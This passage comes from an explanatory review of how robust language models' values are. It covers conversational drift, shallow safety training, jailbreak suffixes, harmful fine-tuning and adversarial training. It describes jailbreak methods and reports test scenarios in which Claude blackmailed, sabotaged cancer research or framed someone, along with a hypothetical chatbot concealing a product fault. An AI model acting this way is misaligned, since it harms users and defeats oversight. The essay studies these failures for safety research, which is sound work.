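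Over eight to ten turns, the divergence $D_t$ from GPT-4.1 fluctuated but didn't keep growing. In the customer experiment, restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. A judging model's scores for staying on task rose from about 2.8 to about 3.4 out of 5.

To show that something was restoring the models to a stable level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change between turns:

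$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t$$

A negative slope $b$ means that a high divergence tends to fall at the next turn, and the line crosses zero at $-a/b$, their estimate of the stable level. All six fitted slopes were negative, but a slope could be negative even if nothing pulled the model back. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around an average $\mu$, the expected next value would be $\mu$ whatever the current value $D_t$. The expected change would then be $\mu - D_t$, a line with a slope of exactly −1. Three of the six slopes were within 0.05 of −1.

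Another slope was −2.44, which would mean that each swing around the stable level is larger than the last. The slopes are probably unreliable because they were fitted to so few turns. The estimated stable levels don't all support the effect of reminders either. The level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders for the larger Llama model, but fell for the other two models.

The levelling off may still be real, but random variation around a fixed level would explain it without any restoring force. This would also fit the finding that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mainly on the latest message. The reminders pulled the models towards an assigned format or a customer's goal, so they provide little evidence about a pull towards the models' training.

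### Where models end up when they talk to each other

When models talk to each other, there is no user whose ordinary requests might keep them in their usual role. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first against copies of themselves and then against other models. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the topic's average to compare replies across topics.

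Debates between copies of the same model started in much the same place for every model but ended in a different region for each. Each model's end points were closer to each other than to any other model's. The pattern was similar when the copies had no assigned side. When the researchers repeated selected debates, they ended in comparable regions.

When two different models debated, each usually moved towards the other. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the points where models A and B end up when debating themselves, and $m_A$ the point where A ends up when debating B. The pull on A is

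$$\text{pull} = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

The measure is 0 if model A makes no progress towards model B's usual end point and 1 if it gets as far as that point in that direction. The average ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which moved least, to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, which moved most. Across 17 pairs, the final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each model had debated itself. The figure ranged from 68% for two small GPT models to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. The models also moved a good deal in directions unrelated to their partner's end point, so a debate doesn't simply average the two.

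The models differed partly in how they conversed. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 were among the models that made their partners more flattering. Opinions followed no single pattern. Some models moved towards neutrality whichever side they had to argue, GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it, and Grok stayed strongly supportive.

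The behaviour a model settles into on its own can also be far from how it normally treats users. Ko and Geiping describe a 2025 Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4, in which over 90% of conversations between two copies went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Roughly speaking, an ideal mixture could do this only if 90% of its weight were on that behaviour from the start. One proposed explanation is that each copy responds with slightly more warmth than it received, and this builds up over many turns. If so, a trained tendency can carry a model away from its usual behaviour as well as back to it.

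### Trained manner or trained values

Most of these measurements concern a model's manner rather than its values. On the Assistant Axis, a model playing an angel is about as far from the default as one playing a demon, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Distance from the Assistant therefore doesn't show whether a model's values have changed or only its persona. It does indicate some risk, since models further from the Assistant gave harmful answers more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, and models close to it very rarely did.

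When Qwen stopped playing the broker, its refusals came back along with its usual style, so its values did return with its manner. This is expected when a jailbreak works by changing the persona, but other artifacts don't change it. The altered photograph, for example, could make Qwen3-VL recommend a stock while still giving advice in its usual cautious way. Such a reply already has the Assistant's manner, so a pull towards that manner would not correct it, and capping might not detect anything wrong.

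Claude Haiku 4.5 also shows that a model that resists one kind of influence may not resist another. Its position was the hardest to shift in the debates, yet a team of Haiku agents abandoned its programming work to focus on whales after messages from one colleague. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because researchers had evolved the whale prompt to spread, while the debating partners weren't trying to convert anyone.

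A model's manner can also change without harming its work. Ding and colleagues had models continue the task from a long coding session. The models reproduced the right tool calls more accurately with the session in context than without it, even though their answers to personal questions had drifted. The researchers attribute the improvement to the retained task details, not the drift.

So far, there is better evidence for a pull towards a trained manner than for a pull towards trained values. Testing them separately would require an artifact that gives a model a goal without changing its style. An experimenter could use one to make the shop's chatbot favour a particular phone, then have users ask for help with spreadsheets and recipes for twenty turns. The next user would be a customer for whom a rival's phone is plainly the better choice. Measuring the chatbot's position on the Assistant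 Axis at the same time would show whether it had returned to its usual manner while still promoting the favoured phone.

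## What does this show about how robust a model's values are?

One argument that the model's values were never robust has three premises: a short, fixed input changes the model's behaviour on most prompts, that behaviour expresses the model's values, and robust values would have survived the input.

The first premise is true of only some models. One suffix made Vicuna-7B comply with 98% of new harmful requests, but the suffixes that Meade and colleagues made using other models had no effect on Llama2-7B-Chat on average. The second premise is open to doubt because most of these attacks changed whether a model refuses, and refusal may be a poor sign of a model's values. The third depends on what robust values have to withstand. A model might keep to its values in every conversation with its users and still fail on a string that took someone days to find.

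### How deep safety training goes

The best evidence for the argument is that safety training seems to change little beyond the opening of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its replies began with one of two stock phrases. The base model answered 68.6% of the same requests harmfully. When the researchers began its replies with an apology and the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%.

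People who write "I cannot" rarely go on to do what they refused, so a model that has only learned to predict text will usually continue safely after those words. Safety training can therefore look successful when it has changed only the first few words of the model's responses.

To see whether it had, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base model at every position of a harmful answer:

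$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\;\big\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to position $k$. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model continues it much as the base model would.

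The likely cause is that training includes few examples of a model stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. When a model instead learns from scores on its own replies, it soon opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so it gets almost no practice in stopping halfway.

Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat that practice by training it on 256 further examples, half of which began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. The table shows how often each attack produced a harmful answer.

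| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Different sampling settings, same prompt | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Optimized suffix, same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Only the last two rows test an optimized artifact, and their results improved least. This fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that a suffix does more than get the model to start its reply by agreeing. Shallow training seems to explain much of the suffixes' success, but not all of it.

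Newer training methods affect more of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged method with standard training on pairs of better and worse answers. Across three models, the staged method suppressed the tokens of harmful answers about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged method. The staged method also made the models harder to attack by supplying the start of their reply. So shallowness comes from how developers train models, and a suffix that worked on a 2023 model can't show that trained values are fragile in general.

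### Glitches or real features

A defender of the model might dismiss adversarial inputs as glitches that have nothing to do with what it learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue against this view for programs that label images. They call anything a program can compute from an image a feature $f$. With two possible labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the correct one:

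$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after an adversary has made the worst change $\delta$ from some permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards a model for using every useful feature, including non-robust ones that an adversary can reverse.

To show that such features exist, the researchers altered each training photograph very slightly so that a standard program would mislabel it, then replaced the correct label with the wrong one. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new program on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On a collection with ten categories, where guessing would score 10%, it got 63.3% right. In a harder version, they gave all the pictures in a given category the same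 wrong label, so whatever a person could see in them pointed to the wrong answer. The new program still got 43.7% right. The slight alterations must have contained patterns that help to identify what is in ordinary photographs.

If refusals work the same way, training directly produces fragile values. Suppose blunt wording predicted which training requests called for a refusal. The model would learn to rely on blunt wording, and an artifact could disguise it. Wallace and colleagues' program similarly relied on a common word as a sign of contradiction.

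However, the argument is weakest for universal inputs. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found that patterns made to work on many images contain far less of this useful signal than alterations made for a single image. Ilyas and colleagues also mention that Nakkiran built adversarial images that exploit no useful features.

Whether a feature counts as robust or fragile also depends on people, who decide which changes to an image shouldn't matter. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them. People can evidently see some of the features the computer uses, even if they wouldn't normally use those features themselves.

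Repeating the relabelling experiment with refusals would test the analogy. An experimenter would add suffixes to harmful requests until a model accepted them, and to harmless requests until it refused them, then train a new model on the resulting wrong labels. If the new model could correctly sort requests without suffixes, the suffixes must exploit something that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Each request would need its own suffix, since the new model could otherwise learn to recognize a single string.

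### Refusals and values

One reply to the argument is that the artifact disables a refusal mechanism without changing the model's values. Refusal depends heavily on a single direction in a model's activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds evidence that a model still has an internal signal of harm while it is writing a harmful answer. The researchers interrupted such answers by inserting the marker tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. The activations at those tokens clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation grew as the answer got longer. Activations at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal.

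A value has to affect what the model does. If a model represents an answer as harmful but writes it anyway, it has kept the knowledge, but that knowledge hasn't changed its behavior. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 continued it in more than half of cases.

The reply also weakens the case that the model had good values in the first place. If a base model given a few words of refusal looks almost as safe as a trained one, then neither having refusals nor losing them is good evidence about a model's values.

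Better evidence would come from cases where the model can express the same value without refusing. When the altered photograph made Qwen3-VL recommend a stock, the model in one case also warned that the price was volatile, so it kept some of its caution. Researchers could test this systematically by adding a refusal-breaking suffix to ordinary questions, such as whether two common medicines are safe to take together, and checking whether the model still mentions the danger.

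### How much a rare string matters

Another reply is that an input found by search is weak evidence about ordinary use. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about $10^{90}$ strings, so nobody will type a working suffix by accident. Even deliberate searches often produce suffixes that work on only a few requests. Arditi and colleagues made 100 suffixes for Qwen 1.8B, each tuned on a single request, and selected one that worked on a wide range of harmful prompts.

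Once someone has found a string, anyone can copy it, so its rarity no longer protects the model. Some failures need no special string. Changing only the sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token, made Llama 2 give harmful answers to 54.9% of requests. Ordinary retraining can also make harmful answers more common. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to summarize everyday dialogues, its rate of harmful answers to plain requests rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although the training data contained no attack. The effect varies between models, as Gemma's rate stayed at about 2%.

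The reply is right that the failure rate under a determined search differs from the failure rate in normal use. Researchers have to measure the rate in normal use separately, by changing things that shouldn't affect a model's values and seeing whether they do.

### Expressed values in ordinary conversations

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave 21 models a standard questionnaire about ten personal values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. Each model first had a short conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. The researchers ranked the ten values by the model's answers and correlated the rankings across topics, so a score of 1 means that the topic did not change the ranking.

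The steadiest model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, scored 0.84. Llama-2-70B-Chat scored 0.47 and its base model 0.17. One study of people found a correlation of 0.59 between the ages of 20 and 28, and another found 0.66 between 10 and 12. This comparison favours the models, because the people had years to change while the models were only given a different topic. A score below the human ones therefore shows instability, but a model that scores higher isn't necessarily steadier than a person.

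The steadier models did not become less stable as conversations lengthened to 43 messages. However, Mixtral became less stable when it played characters from Tolkien's books. The researchers ranked the characters on each value, for example from the most to the least benevolent, and correlated the rankings across topics. The correlation fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43, as the characters drifted towards similar values. This resembles the pull towards a trained manner described in the previous section. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

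Questionnaire scores also predict actions only loosely. Kovač and colleagues let the same characters give coins to a beggar. Those who scored higher on benevolence gave more, but even for the best model the correlation was below 0.3.

Newer and larger models were sensitive to the layout of the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes don't affect a question's meaning, but they often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between the people of 15 countries.

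Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues got a similar result when they made the model choose between lives in two countries. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it every time, for every pair of 11 countries and in both orders. They take this as a sign that models construct preferences to fit the question. But because the neutral answers were so consistent, GPT-4o may instead have held a steady view that lives are equal, which it couldn't express in the forced choice.

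None of these changes to layout or topic were optimized, but Khan and colleagues did use optimized text in one test, where they tried to make models answer like people from a particular country. With a handwritten prompt, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as people in different countries were from each other. With prompts from an automatic search, they were 1.94 times as far, so people from another country still matched a nation's opinions more closely than the models did. A model's expressed values may therefore be easy to disturb but hard to replace with a chosen set.

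A model's actions can also depend on small details. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage cancer research in a fictional scenario. It did so considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". They suspect that the model partly stopped playing the character its safety training had shaped and fell back on what it had learned from stories about how AIs behave. The names weren't optimized to cause this failure, so it could also occur in normal use when an operator renames the model.

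### Overridden or changed

An artifact doesn't change a model's weights, so one could say it temporarily overrides the model's values without damaging them.

This is a good reply to the claim that the model's values are gone, but values that anyone can easily bypass aren't robust, even if the model follows them perfectly afterwards.

An optimized input that is re-applied in each conversation stops affecting the model once someone removes it, but a change to the weights lasts through every conversation until someone retrains or replaces the model. Such a change can take little training. Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps on 100 harmful examples.

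### Training against attacks

The same openness to training gives developers a way to make values more robust. The most direct method is adversarial training, which Ilyas and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\, L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. At each step, an inner search looks for the change $\delta$ that does most harm, and the trainer then adjusts the weights to reduce the harm. For images, this forces a program to give up useful features that an adversary could reverse. That can cost accuracy, though Ilyas and colleagues describe cases where it need not.

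The inner search is much harder with text. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that automatic attacks on language models did worse than attacks written by hand. Training against a weak search might make a model robust to that search but to few other attacks.

Instead of searching slowly over tokens, a trainer can add $\delta$ to the model's activations and optimize it in small steps, as with a soft prompt or steering vector. This is appealing as a defense against universal inputs because any string, including one that nobody has found yet, can affect the model only through its activations. Training against every shift up to a certain size would therefore cover all the strings whose effect stays within that size, but not strings that shift the activations further or in layers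 the training left out. Schwinn and colleagues regard attacks on a model's internal states as useful mainly to developers, who still have to test the model with real text.

Both methods protect only against the changes the trainer allowed for. Schwinn and colleagues recall that image programs trained to withstand tiny pixel changes could fail when someone altered the colours. They also note that putting a harmful request in the past tense got past the safeguards of most leading language models at the time. The mixture theorem also suggests that some gap in protection will remain, though training can make the prompts that exploit it harder to find.

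### Teaching reasons

Another approach is to improve the model's values and hope they hold in situations the training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in three fictional tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The starting rate was 22%.

Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI did the right thing. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then used answers in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

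A very different set of examples did equally well with one twenty-eighth of the data. Each example showed an AI advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma. The AI never had to act, yet the training carried over to tests in which it worked alone and used tools. The improvement seems to have come mainly from well-reasoned advice, and the subject of ethics alone did little. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, almost as high as with no training.

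Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts.

Examples of good behaviour may not determine which values a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models adopted different values in new situations. A developer who checks only the behaviour covered by the shared training could miss the difference.

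Good scores on a chosen test are weak evidence for the same reason. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude independently found training fixes for ten kinds of failure, such as violating privacy. All ten improved scores on their target benchmarks without reducing the models' abilities. But Kutasov and colleagues had earlier found that training directly on scenarios like those in their tests improved the test scores but not the results of a separate set of audits.

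*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less optimistic than *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also saw narrow training fail and had to try many versions of their data before finding one that generalized. But Lindsey was writing seven months later, which suggests that their success is still not typical.

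None of the results on teaching reasons or shaping character involved an optimized input. A model that has learned why blackmail is wrong may be harder to redirect with a suffix, or the suffix may work just as well because it acts before any reasoning begins. An experimenter could test this by running the same search against two of Kutasov and colleagues' models, one trained on right actions and one trained on reasons, to see which takes longer to break. Kutasov and colleagues also tried something close to adversarial training, placing an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers during training. This reduced misbehaviour more than training on the answers alone, but the instruction was handwritten, so the result is weak evidence about strings found by search.

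### What a fair measurement would need

Schwinn and colleagues argue that tests of language models mix up two questions, whether a model has a value at all and whether it keeps that value under attack. Some tests, for instance, count copying a protected text as a security failure, even for models whose developers never trained them not to. A measurement should therefore name one value and score the model on it before any attack. If $v$ scores a reply from 0 to 1 for that value, the shift that artifact $a$ causes on prompt $x$ is

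$$\Delta(x) = v\big(f(x)\big) - v\big(f(x; a)\big)$$

A report should give both the size of the shift and the share of held-out prompts affected, because very different changes can produce the same average $\Delta$. An artifact that lowers every score by 0.1 has the same average as one that takes a tenth of the scores from 1 to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The first might make a chatbot slightly less frank with everybody, while the second might make it lie outright to one customer in ten. The report should also compare the shift with the effect of changes that ought to be harmless, such as reversing the answer options, because Khan and colleagues found that these can have large effects by themselves.

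Measuring how long the effect lasts takes at least three tests. The experimenter can continue the conversation for many turns with the optimized input in place, delete the input and continue, and then open a new conversation containing only what the model wrote. A model might fail the first test and pass the other two, which would mean that its values give way while the input is present but recover once it is removed.

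Any measure of the effort needed to find the artifact has to include failed searches. If 100 searches yield one suffix that works widely, finding it took all 100, and its success rate should be measured on prompts used neither in the searches nor in choosing the suffix. The search for a self-spreading template in *Share-Borne AI Virus* took over 30 times as many trial runs on one model as on another. A single success rate wouldn't show that difference, so success rates at several limits on the number of trial runs would be more informative. It also matters whether the search needed the model's weights or only its replies.

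A search that finds no such input is weak evidence of robustness unless the search was strong. In Schwinn and colleagues' terms, an attack gives a lower bound on the worst possible shift. An upper bound requires a mathematical proof, which is out of practical reach for large language models. Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing the search on a model that has learned to reveal a secret key only when its input contains a hidden trigger. A working input exists for that model, so a search that misses it is too weak to be evidence that any other model is robust. They accept that such simple tests could miss attacks that only people would think of, and that real products put filters around the model.

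Finally, the experimenter should identify what the artifact changed. Suppose a string makes the shop's chatbot deny that a phone has a faulty battery. The chatbot may only be repeating a fixed sentence, or it may have become careless with the truth about everything. It may also be working to hide the fault, in which case it would change its story for a customer who has read about the battery and would delete a critical review if it could. If the experimenter asked only the original question, all three would count as failures of honesty. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to ask about other products, test how the chatbot answers a customer who knows about the fault, and give it the ability to delete reviews.
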